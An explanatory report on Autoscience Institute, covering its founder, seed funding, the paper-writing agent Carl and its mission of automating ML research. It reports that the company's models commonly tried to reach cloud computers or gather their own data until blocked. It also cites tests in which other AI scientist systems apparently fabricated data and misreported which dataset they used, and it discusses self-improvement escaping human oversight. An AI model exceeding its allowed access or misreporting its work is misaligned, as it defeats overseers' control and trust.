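# Autoscience Institute: founders, funding and the mission of automating AI research

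## Who founded Autoscience and who funds it

Autoscience Institute is a venture-funded company in the San Francisco Bay Area that builds AI systems to do research in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Much of this research consists of proposing a change to a model or its training, coding the change, running it and comparing the results. All of this happens on a computer, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. Eliot Cowan is the company's chief executive. Autoscience first drew notice in March 2025 with Carl, a system that writes research papers, some of which passed peer review at academic workshops. A year later, the company announced $14 million from investors.

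Carl belongs to a class of systems that their makers call "AI scientists". *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, an Undark article by Claudia López Lloreda, explains that these systems combine several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Cowan told the magazine that Carl differs from a chatbot because its job is to generate ideas, test them and produce findings. Autoscience later added Mira, a commercial product. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported in March 2026 that Carl comes up with hypotheses and writes papers, while Mira puts research ideas directly into the models that customers already run. Cowan said that once a system can produce plenty of research ideas, the bottleneck becomes "implementing those research ideas in your model." Semafor described the product as a system of agents that read public papers, plug into a company's machine-learning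 tools and run experiments to improve its models.

Autoscience runs many of these agents at once. Cowan told R&D World that it is useful to have 100 systems work independently towards the same goal and to keep the best result. If each attempt independently finds an improvement with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 2% chance per attempt becomes about 87% over 100 attempts. The real gain is probably smaller because copies of one system tend to repeat each other's mistakes. The method also needs a trustworthy score for picking the best result. Cowan called the outcomes "meaningfully better" than those of a single attempt but gave no figures.

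### Cowan's account of the origin

Carl, Autoscience's AI agent, started as a way for Cowan to get through coursework. Buntz (2025) interviewed him for *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...*. Cowan had earlier worked on machine-learning projects at MIT and at X, the speculative-technology laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He had several final projects to juggle for machine-learning seminar courses and found the process "quite systematic and repetitive". So he wrote software to test how well a language-model agent, a model that can take actions such as running code, could think up ideas, read research, implement the ideas and write the paper.

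He said the software did "a surprisingly good job" and considerably sped up one of the projects. He concluded that AI systems were very close to automating AI research, which led to the company's founding. He told Buntz that the company aims to condense ten years of AI research into one.

This is one person's recollection of one project. Buntz did not name the courses, the university or the year, and Cowan did not say how much time he saved. The account fits what Autoscience later built, since Carl performs the same steps as the student software. One difference is that the company has had to restrict Carl. Cowan told Buntz that the company's models commonly try to connect to cloud computers or collect their own data, and that Autoscience had "completely blocked off" Carl's ability to do so in the experiments behind its workshop papers.

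Patent records support the part of the story about X. The patent directory Trea has a page, *Eliot Julien Cowan*, for an inventor in Redwood City, California. It lists five US patents that belong to X Development LLC, the laboratory's legal entity. Three concern wildfires, and two concern generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data while a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. The page also lists twelve published applications, some of which are earlier stages of the same patents. The applications extend the work to mapping fires and predicting how they behave.

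One of the patents, *Wildfire identification in imagery* (Cowan, 2024), covers a method for finding wildfires in satellite images. X Development applied for it on 6 July 2021, so the inventor was working with the laboratory by then. The patent office took three years to grant it, so the grant dates don't show when Cowan left. We can infer fairly safely that the inventor and the chief executive are the same man, because the name, the laboratory and the field all match, and Autoscience has used a Redwood City address. The only evidence of Cowan's connection to MIT is his own account and the company's, and neither specifies a degree or a post.

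### Founders, founding date and location

It is unclear whether Cowan founded the company alone. Buntz and R&D World both call him "founder and CEO", but Undark calls him "co-founder". In the press release announcing its funding, Autoscience described itself as "the former Google X, MIT, and Harvard team" but named only Cowan. Buntz's account of Cowan's career includes X and MIT but not Harvard, so the Harvard connection is either a colleague's or a part of Cowan's own past that he did not bring up. Such a colleague could be an early employee rather than a founder. None of these sources names a second founder.

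Autoscience was probably founded in 2024. Four business directories give that year: Preqin's *Autoscience Institute* (private investment data), Built In SF's *Autoscience Institute* (technology employers), General Catalyst's *Autoscience Institute* (the job board of the company's lead investor), and Simplify's *Autoscience* (job search). Other databases give 2022 or 2023. In a report on Carl on 3 March 2025, AI News (2025) called the company "newly-formed", which fits 2024 better than the earlier years.

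| Source | Founded | Location | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscience | – | San Mateo | – |
| Preqin | 2024 | San Mateo | – |
| Built In SF | 2024 | San Francisco, with a second office in Redwood | 6 |
| General Catalyst | 2024 | San Francisco | 1–10 |
| Simplify | 2024 | San Francisco | 11–50 |

The four directories are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because such sites often draw on the same company data. They also contain errors. General Catalyst's job board describes Autoscience as automating vehicles and transforming transportation, which contradicts everything the company and General Catalyst's own managing director have said about it. Preqin lists the founder's background as technology startups and doesn't mention X or MIT. An incorporation record would establish the legal founding date, but none of the four directories cites one. According to TrademarkDir's *AUTOSCIENCE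 Trademark*, Autoscience filed its trademark application on 29 October 2025 from an address in Redwood City, but the entry doesn't give a formation date. The best available founding year is 2024, though it could be wrong.

Sources also disagree on whether Autoscience is based in San Francisco, San Mateo or Redwood City. This matters less, because the three cities are close together in the Bay Area and a small company can easily move between them or keep an address in more than one. As of March 2026, the company gave its location as San Mateo.

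Built In SF's count of six employees probably dates from the spring of 2025, since the accompanying text says the company "just announced" Carl's workshop papers. Simplify gives a larger and seemingly later figure, but it also reports the same 8% fall in headcount over six months, one year and two years, which casts doubt on its data. Autoscience was very small when it introduced Carl and was probably still small when it raised its money. R&D World reported in March 2026 that the company was hiring machine-learning scientists and software engineers.

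### How the seed round worked

In a seed round, a young company sells investors shares or rights to future shares. According to Simplify, it is usually the first official round after "pre-seed" money, when the startup has a prototype or a concept. The company typically spends the money on developing the product, testing the market and starting to build a team. The lead investor usually negotiates the terms and often invests the most, and the others join on much the same terms.

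The central term of an investment deal is the valuation, which is what both sides agree the company is worth once the investors' money has arrived. The investors' share of the company is the amount they invest divided by that valuation. For example, $14 million invested at a hypothetical valuation of $70 million would buy 20%. Many young companies postpone setting a valuation by selling a right to receive shares in a later round, often at a discount to the price that later investors pay or with a cap on the valuation used to set the price. Autoscience has announced neither a valuation nor the form of its deal, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the company its investors own.

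Autoscience announced its funding round, led by the large American venture capital firm General Catalyst, on 18 March 2026. The other investors were Toyota Ventures, the carmaker's venture arm; Perplexity Fund, the investment fund of the AI search company Perplexity; MaC Ventures; and S32 (Section 32). Autoscience did not say how much each investor contributed. Two of the five have acknowledged the investment on their own sites. General Catalyst lists Autoscience on its job board, and Toyota Ventures includes it in a portfolio with many robotics, vehicle, satellite and battery companies. That portfolio also includes another company working on automating research, Axiom, which is developing an AI mathematician.

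Autoscience says it raised $14 million, a figure repeated by R&D World, Semafor and Simplify. Preqin lists $10.92 million for the same month with the same lead investor and doesn't explain the difference. The company's figure is more likely to be right, since the company knows what it raised, but the press coverage adds little independent support because it follows the announcement. A securities filing could settle the question, but none has turned up.

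There is no public sign of a funding round before the seed round. Simplify lists only one round and total funding of $14 million. Autoscience did not say in its announcement how it had paid for its earlier work, including during the year between Carl's debut and the seed round. As of early December 2026, there is also no public sign of a later round, a sale or a change of chief executive. The company was still active in the spring. TrademarkDir shows that it answered the trademark office's objections in April, and the office published the mark for opposition, the stage at which other firms may object, on 19 May.

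### What the money is for

Autoscience said it would use the money to enlarge its engineering team and extend its service to "a select group of Fortune 500 and large private companies" that train specialized models where errors are costly. It calls this a managed service, meaning that Autoscience runs the system for the customer. The company plans for hundreds of automated research scientists to work on a customer's models at once, continuously producing and deploying improvements. Its first deployments are aimed at financial applications, manufacturing and fraud detection.

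Autoscience named no customers and disclosed no revenue in the announcement. Cowan argued to R&D World that customers would pay because some companies take months, or more than a year, to work the latest research into their models, and over a year the delay can make a "six- or seven-figure" difference to their bottom line. This is his own estimate, and he named no company to support it. If it is right, it suggests a rough limit on the price, because a customer that stands to gain a few hundred thousand dollars a year will not pay more than that.

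In the press release, General Catalyst managing director Yuri Sagalov gave a more modest reason for investing than Cowan, who spoke of compressing a decade of research. Sagalov said that the pace and scale of experimentation were an increasingly important challenge in machine learning, and that as research output grows, teams want better ways to "test, validate, and translate new ideas into production systems". He was excited by the company's progress towards automating that workflow. Investors' remarks in a portfolio company's press release are always favourable, so these are weak evidence of how well the technology works. They are better evidence of what General Catalyst thinks it has bought. Judging by Sagalov's description, that is a faster way for machine-learning teams to get from an idea to a working model.

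Sagalov founded Wayfinder Ventures, a seed-stage investment firm. According to Wayfinder, he was a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2018. The firm's second fund, of $35 million, invests between $300,000 and $1 million in each company.

The $14 million seed round that Autoscience announced is more than four times the $3.3 million that Simplify gives as the industry standard, but it is small among companies that want to automate science. Semafor noted that a Singapore-based laboratory running pharmaceutical and biotechnology experiments had raised $45 million the previous December. Lila Sciences, which General Catalyst has also backed, raised $200 million in its seed round and another $235 million in September 2025. Simplify counts Lila among the threats to Autoscience and puts its total funding at $550 million.

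Autoscience probably needs less money than Lila, which is building automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials science and has to buy robots and instruments for them. Autoscience's experiments run entirely on computers, so its main costs are presumably salaries and computing time. Its computing costs could still grow quickly, because it proposes to run hundreds of automated researchers at once for each customer.

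## The mission of automating AI research

Autoscience wants to do many years of AI research in a short time by taking people out of the work. In April 2025 Cowan told Buntz that the company hoped to condense "10 years of AI research into a single year" and was "focused on achieving full autonomy, without human intervention." It could then scale up, he said, to potentially hundreds of thousands of automated scientists building on each other's work. In its March 2026 funding announcement, Autoscience said it aimed to compress "a decade of machine learning research into months", which would bring new AI capabilities to scientists and a competitive edge to its customers.

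Doing ten years of research in one year is a tenfold speed-up. Doing a decade of research in "months" is a twentyfold speed-up if it takes six months, but only about elevenfold if it takes eleven, so the later version may be hardly more ambitious than the earlier one. The clearer change is that the later version mentions customers, who don't come up in the 2025 interview. Cowan has not said how he would measure a year's worth of research. He could count papers, experiments or improvements in the resulting models, which can grow at very different rates.

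### Why Cowan wants full autonomy

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work instantly while the other 20 days stay as they were. The project now takes 20 days, a fivefold speed-up, and better AI cannot increase that unless it takes over some of the remaining work. In general, if AI does a share f of the work instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). A tenfold speed-up needs 90% automation, and a twentyfold one needs 95%. A company with Cowan's target must therefore automate more than 80% of the work or help people do the rest faster.

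Full autonomy would not remove every delay. A model that takes a week to train will take a week whether a person or an agent starts the run. Running experiments in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on each other's results.

Cowan conceded in 2025 that people were better at long-range planning, and he called combining human strategy with a language model's reading capacity "the first step". Others would keep that combination for longer. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully and is prone to misalignment, meaning it may pursue goals its makers did not intend. On this view, people and AI will make faster and safer progress together than AI will alone. The main disagreement is over whether people slow the process down more than they speed it up by catching its mistakes.

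### Is human effort the bottleneck?

Cowan and his company base their case on four claims. Machine learning is limited by people's capacity to come up with ideas and test them, rather than by computing power or data. People cannot keep up with the research literature, but AI can. Many agents working on the same problem, with the best result kept, do better than one. Faster AI research will produce tools that speed up other sciences.

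Autoscience makes its claim about the bottleneck only for "many machine learning teams", and the claim fits the leading AI companies poorly. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls computing power ("compute") "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also says that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities, but researchers need compute to find those algorithms. Denain and Wu explain that companies use a great deal of compute before the final training run to test ideas at various scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release.

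Data may also matter more than Autoscience suggests. According to the research group Epoch AI, most of the progress usually credited to new algorithms might come from better data. Much of the measured gain in efficiency might also come from a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs. Epoch AI stresses that estimates in this field are very uncertain, and that different assumptions could change some of them nearly tenfold.

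*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, if research compute stays fixed, a tenfold speed-up takes about 66 times as much labour, and a twentyfold one about 230 times as much. Autoscience could argue that such increases are achievable because AI agents are easy to copy, but running the agents also takes compute, which leaves less for the experiments they propose.

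The claim is more plausible for the customers Autoscience seeks. A fraud-detection model is often small enough to train quickly on modest hardware, and a bank with three machine-learning specialists may well run out of staff time before it runs out of computing power. So the premise may hold for the company's business even if it fails for AI research as a whole, which the company aims to automate.

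### Reading everything and trying everything

Autoscience's press release said that more than 2,000 machine-learning papers are published each week. R&D World counted roughly 3,500 to 4,000 papers a month, or about 810 to 920 a week, in cs.AI, the artificial-intelligence category of the preprint server arXiv. Both figures can be right, because machine learning has its own category and many papers appear under language or computer vision. Cowan told Semafor that reading 10 papers a week is very hard, while AI systems can read 17,000. He did not say how long that would take, but at 2,000 papers a week, 17,000 is more than eight weeks' output.

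By any of these counts, there are too many papers for anyone to read. R&D World cites research suggesting that the volume doubles about every 23 months, or grows by roughly 44% a year. It is less clear how much researchers lose by skipping most of the papers. Cowan said they read what their colleagues talk about or what they come across at conferences. This filter is crude but probably catches many of the important papers. He didn't estimate how many useful ideas researchers miss.

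Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience sometimes produces "more papers than we can even read ourselves", and that there might soon be research "based on prior research that no human has ever read."

Running many agents at once makes sense when their results are easy to check. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, where a computer can easily verify a candidate, generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved results on problems open for decades. Machine learning is harder because testing an idea usually means training a model, and the score is noisy. Suppose 100 agents each propose a change that does nothing, and test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. On average, the best of the 100 will look about half a point better than the original model. Retesting it on fresh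 data would show that the improvement isn't real, but this requires more data and compute.

Cowan expressed hope of helping other sciences, naming biomedicine and materials science. This hope has some support. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results. The Chalmers team built it by adding language models and automated reasoning to Eve, an existing robot scientist, so advances in AI carried over to a biology laboratory. Two of the researchers said such systems will, for now, augment scientists rather than replace them.

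However, yeast experiments still take time because the yeast has to grow. Zitnik points out that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If laboratory work takes half of a project's time, even AI that did the rest instantly would only double the project's speed.

### How far automation has come elsewhere

In a limited sense, full autonomy already exists outside Autoscience. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that thinks up an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. But producing an acceptable paper is much easier than speeding up the field, and the best evidence on speed comes from the largest AI companies.

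OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

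OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability.

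Success also depended heavily on the task. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The low rate matters for Mira, which Autoscience sells as a way to get improvements into models already in use. The low rate supports Cowan's view that implementation is a bottleneck, but also suggests that it is hard to automate.

The same report included a hypothetical question about what OpenAI's researchers would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. This suggests that they value a given percentage of their compute more than the same percentage of their colleagues, which is further evidence that compute still limits research.

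The best source on the overall speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on an index of benchmark tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

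Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli also disputes the 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more compute for experiments as its researchers sped up. Counting that compute brings AI's share below half in Tadepalli's model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

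A doubling looks far short of Cowan's tenfold, but the comparison depends on what he means by research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in three steps:

- A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and its training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
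- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Anthropic may already have reached Cowan's 2025 target if a year of research means a year of researchers' labour. If it means a year of improvement in the models, the best-documented case is about two years of improvement in one year.

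### What room this leaves a small company

Cowan's vision of hundreds of thousands of automated scientists is no longer unusual. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow to that size within a year or two. These laboratories can also pay for it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Autoscience's seed round would cover that level of AI use for 23 researchers for a year, with nothing left for salaries.

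Even firms much larger than Autoscience are held back by a lack of money for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Autoscience has little chance of winning a race to build the best general model, and competing in one isn't part of its sales pitch.

Cowan told R&D World that today's models are "very good generalists" and that he wants to create models "specialized in creating other AI models." Autoscience would sell this tool and also use it to train its own models. OpenAI's uneven success rates leave gaps that a specialist could fill, and customers with private data and unusual models may get little attention from the big laboratories. But OpenAI is working on the same speciality and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cowan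 has published no comparison between his system and a leading general model on the same customer's problem. That comparison would show whether the specialisation is worth paying for.

### Objections to the mission

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tested whether such systems do the research they report. According to Undark, his team examined The AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and Agent Laboratory, from the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University. The team added noise to a dataset to make perfect accuracy impossible, yet The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. Both systems seem to have sometimes made up data, analyzed it and reported that they had used the original dataset. Shah wants journals and conferences to inspect the logs and code behind AI-written research, since the problem may not be visible in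 the finished paper.

Shah did not test Carl, so the results don't establish that Autoscience's system does the same, but they show what an outsider would need to check. Cowan told Undark that the company holds Carl's experiments to the ethical standards of an academic institution, with measures to prevent plagiarism and false attribution and to make results reproducible. Reproducible results would help catch invented data, but only if someone reruns the experiments. A paying customer can check more directly by measuring whether its own model improved.

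Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to the aim of automating research. He welcomes tools that make people better at science but told Undark that "automating ourselves out of the process is terrible." David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, sees many opportunities in AI's ability to connect huge numbers of variables. But he objects that science is a shared human practice, shaped by institutions and by judgements about which questions deserve an answer, and that a predictive model captures only a small part of it.

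Sakana AI has replied to worries about jobs by saying that scientists' role will change and "move up the food chain". Autoscience can't easily give the same answer, because it offers customers the output of a full research division "without the headcount" and describes its work as "effectively automating the role of the AI researcher and engineer." Cowan expects AI systems to drive most research eventually. On jobs, the company and its critics largely agree about what the goal is but disagree about whether it is good.

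The most serious worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces them or their successors. A flaw in one generation could pass to the next, or grow, faster than people could find it. According to R&D World, recursive self-improvement has been a goal of Autoscience since it began. Cowan said the company had designed its system to enable it, and that using the system to improve its own training was "certainly on our roadmap".

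Companies pursuing the same goal with far greater resources share the worry. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Cowan's phrase "without human intervention" is not quite the opposite, since people can oversee a process without intervening in it. But to oversee it, they have to be able to follow what it produces, and Autoscience already produces more papers than its staff can read.

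Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that leading laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the twentyfold pace that Autoscience's mission may imply, that wait would equal roughly three to five years of research at the ordinary rate. This would be a serious setback for a company that wants to do a decade of research in months. However, the rule would probably not apply to Autoscience, because Amodei is concerned with the most powerful general models and Autoscience works on specialised ones.

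Jeff Clune, who also works on self-improving AI, responds to the safety worry in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He argues that humanity will inevitably build such systems, so people who care about safety should be among the builders, and that the same methods can make AI development safer. His argument depends on the quality of the safety work that accompanies it.

Autoscience does not appear to have published an argument of this kind or a safety policy. The closest it has come is the list of research standards Cowan gave Undark and his remark that the company cut off Carl's access to cloud computers in its workshop experiments. Neither covers what Autoscience would do if its system began to improve its own training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories disclose how much of their research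 AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and how the laboratories use their compute. A company of Autoscience's size could report all three in a page or two.

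## Research institute, applied lab or startup

Autoscience is almost certainly a for-profit corporation. It has published a little research, and it intends to earn its money from large companies. The word "institute" in its formal name can suggest a nonprofit, a habit of publishing research for others to check, or income from grants and donations instead of customers, but an organisation can have any one of these without the others.

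### Legal form

Autoscience Institute appears to be a corporation. The best record of its legal form is its application to register AUTOSCIENCE as a US trademark. TrademarkDir, a commercial copy of the US Patent and Trademark Office's records, lists the owner as Autoscience Institute with entity type 03, which the office's *Trademark Applications Daily XML DTD Element Documentation (V2.0)* defines as "Corporation". Another commercial copy gives the same code, and a copying error in a two-digit field is unlikely.

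Code 03 does not show whether Autoscience is a nonprofit, because a nonprofit corporation would normally come under 03 too. The USPTO list has 21 codes, including separate ones for foundations, trusts and limited liability companies, but none for nonprofits.

The seed round is better evidence that Autoscience is a for-profit company. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so venture funds would have no stake to buy. Autoscience's advertisement for a machine-learning research scientist also offers an "equity package", meaning a stake in the company. A nonprofit could own the name while a separate company takes the investment, but there is no public sign of a second entity.

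Autoscience Institute's name is weak evidence of what kind of organization it is. Delaware, where many venture-funded companies incorporate, requires a corporation's name to include a word such as "incorporated", "company" or "institute". It is unclear whether Autoscience incorporated there.

The trademark application covers AI research and three commercial services: consulting on online software, consulting on the development of AI products, and designing AI software. Lawyers tend to draft these lists broadly, so the list doesn't show how the company divides its time, but it does show that by October 2025 the company planned to sell software and advice under the name.

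FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, builds AI scientists called Robin and Kosmos. Robin searched the literature for a drug that might treat a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. In November 2025 FutureHouse launched a commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, according to Undark, so donors can support the research and investors can buy into the business. Autoscience does its research and commercial work in one corporation, so work for publication has to compete with work for customers. Most US charities must also make public an annual return that shows their income, spending and highest salaries, which a private company like Autoscience does not have to do.

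### Carl's workshop papers

A for-profit company can still work like an academic group. Sakana AI, for example, described its AI Scientist in *Nature* with university researchers. Autoscience came closest to working this way in early 2025, when it submitted four of Carl's papers to workshops at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshops accepted three after double-blind review.

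AI News reported on 3 March 2025 that people had helped Carl in four ways:

- They gave Carl "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages, to avoid wasting computing power.
- They corrected citations and formatting.
- They copied and pasted the output of some OpenAI models that Carl could not reach automatically.
- For the first paper only, they helped write the section on related work and polished the language.

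Autoscience said the stop signals did not influence the specifics of the research, but they could still have influenced the acceptance rate. If people stopped nine weak projects for every one they let through, three acceptances out of four would reflect their judgement as well as Carl's ability. AI News does not report how many projects people stopped.

Before submitting Carl's work, the company's staff read every line of its code, reran the experiments and checked that the ideas were new. Researchers from universities including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley also checked the work at a hackathon. Many workshop papers get less checking than this, although AI News's account comes from the company and does not name the researchers.

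Autoscience then withdrew the accepted papers. It argued that legitimate results belong in the public record whatever produced them, but that readers should be able to tell AI work from human work. According to AI News, it wanted to avoid controversy while conferences worked out their rules. The article does not mention whether ICLR's organisers knew in advance that the papers came from an AI.

The company also said it would propose a workshop for AI-written research at NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. There is no public sign that it took place. The organisers of a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on automated research describe their track for AI-authored papers as the first at a NeurIPS workshop, which suggests that Autoscience's workshop did not happen. Autoscience may still have submitted a proposal, since conferences rarely publicise the ones they reject.

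In June 2026, NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of 969 submissions to its position-paper track, or 28.2%, got the maximum score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. That score indicates substantial use of AI throughout a paper, but doesn't mean AI wrote every word. Given these results, Autoscience's view that AI work should carry a label looks sensible.

### The full-length paper

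In April 2025 Autoscience told Buntz that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. The paper developed an idea from the earlier submissions. The company said that this time people made only minor edits to citations and formatting.

The paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, asks how early a language model's refusal of a request becomes visible inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, h. Carl's experiment took these numbers at the first token (a word or part of a word) of the model's reply and used logistic regression to estimate the probability of a refusal:

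P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to examples. On examples not used in the fitting, the method predicted refusals with 93.1% accuracy. Changing the numbers could also reverse the model's decision, which is evidence that they help cause the refusal.

The 93.1% is hard to judge because the abstract doesn't say how many of the test requests the model refused. If it refused half, guessing would score 50% and the result is strong. If it refused 90%, always predicting refusal would score 90%, and the method would add little. The model has already read the whole request at this point, so it is not very surprising that the decision is visible. The paper is a small, conventional study of a real question in AI safety.

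ICLR lists the paper on its website, so Autoscience apparently did not withdraw this one. The abstract does not mention Carl, though the paper may disclose its origin elsewhere.

Cowan told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building", just as it does for human scientists, and also contributes to the scientific community. Withdrawing the first papers preserved most of the credibility but gave up much of the contribution. The emphasis on publishing seems to have faded since then, as the March 2026 funding announcement cites the 2025 workshop result and no later paper. Cowan also said that the company feeds the results of its studies back into its own collection, so much of its systems' output probably stays inside the company. It still offers recruits "publication support", which suggests that staff can publish. On this evidence, Autoscience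 works more like a corporate laboratory that publishes occasionally than like an academic institute.

### Was Carl first?

Autoscience says its system was the first AI to produce a peer-reviewed research paper. Sakana AI makes nearly the same claim for The AI Scientist-v2, which had a paper pass review at a different workshop of the same conference.

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that, before the experiment, ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to it and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones. Everyone agreed in advance that Sakana would withdraw any paper that passed.

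| | Carl's first papers | The AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed review | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Venue | Tiny Papers track | "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop |
| Human changes to the text | Citations and formatting; more in the first paper | None |
| Human selection | Stop or continue signals | Filtering at each stage |
| Reviewers' scores | Rejection on average, according to Sakana AI | 6, 7 and 6 for the successful paper |
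| Final decision by organisers | Accepted | None, because of the agreed withdrawal |

Autoscience has a reasonable case that ICLR workshops accepted its papers before The AI Scientist's. Scientific American reports the company's claim, and Sakana, which developed The AI Scientist, calls the two sets of submissions concurrent.

Sakana has the better case on autonomy. In a footnote that does not name Autoscience but matches its papers, Sakana points out that people wrote or edited parts of the rival work. Cowan's description of Carl's research as "end-to-end" AI-generated is hard to reconcile with the human help on the first paper. The difference is smaller on selection. Clune and his co-authors write in *Nature* that they manually picked the most promising outputs of The AI Scientist at each stage. They argue that the successful papers would have appeared anyway, only at greater cost. Autoscience's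 defence of its stop signals is similar.

The full-length paper had less human help, but it doesn't clearly support Autoscience's claim to be first, because Buntz reported its acceptance on 26 April, after Sakana announced its own result.

The two companies also disagree about whose papers faced the harder test. Sakana says that the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements than most ICLR workshops, and that its organisers accepted Carl's papers even though reviewers on average recommended rejection. Autoscience told Buntz that Carl's papers, unlike Sakana's, had passed "meta-review", the stage at which organisers weigh the reviews and make the final decision. Both claims can be true, but if Sakana is right about the scores, Carl's papers got in only because the organisers overrode the reviewers at meta-review, so passing it doesn't show that they were stronger. Sakana's paper didn't go through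 that stage, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

Autoscience also compares its acceptance rate of three out of four with Sakana's one out of three. With so few papers, the difference means little. If the papers were equally good and faced the same standard, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in Autoscience's favour about 37% of the time. Autoscience objects too that Sakana chose a niche workshop devoted to negative results, where a failed idea can make a good paper. Sakana replies that it chose the workshop for its broad scope, and that science needs negative results.

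Neither company's papers had to meet a high standard. Sakana's workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main ICLR conference. If each paper had an independent 70% chance, at least three out of four would be accepted about 65% of the time. At the main conference's rate, this would happen about 10% of the time. The Tiny Papers track's acceptance rate may have been different, but Sakana describes the track's aim as inclusive. Three acceptances therefore show that Carl could write passable workshop papers, but they don't show that it was better than the people who submitted alongside it. Sakana's researchers judged that none of their own three papers was good enough for the main conference.

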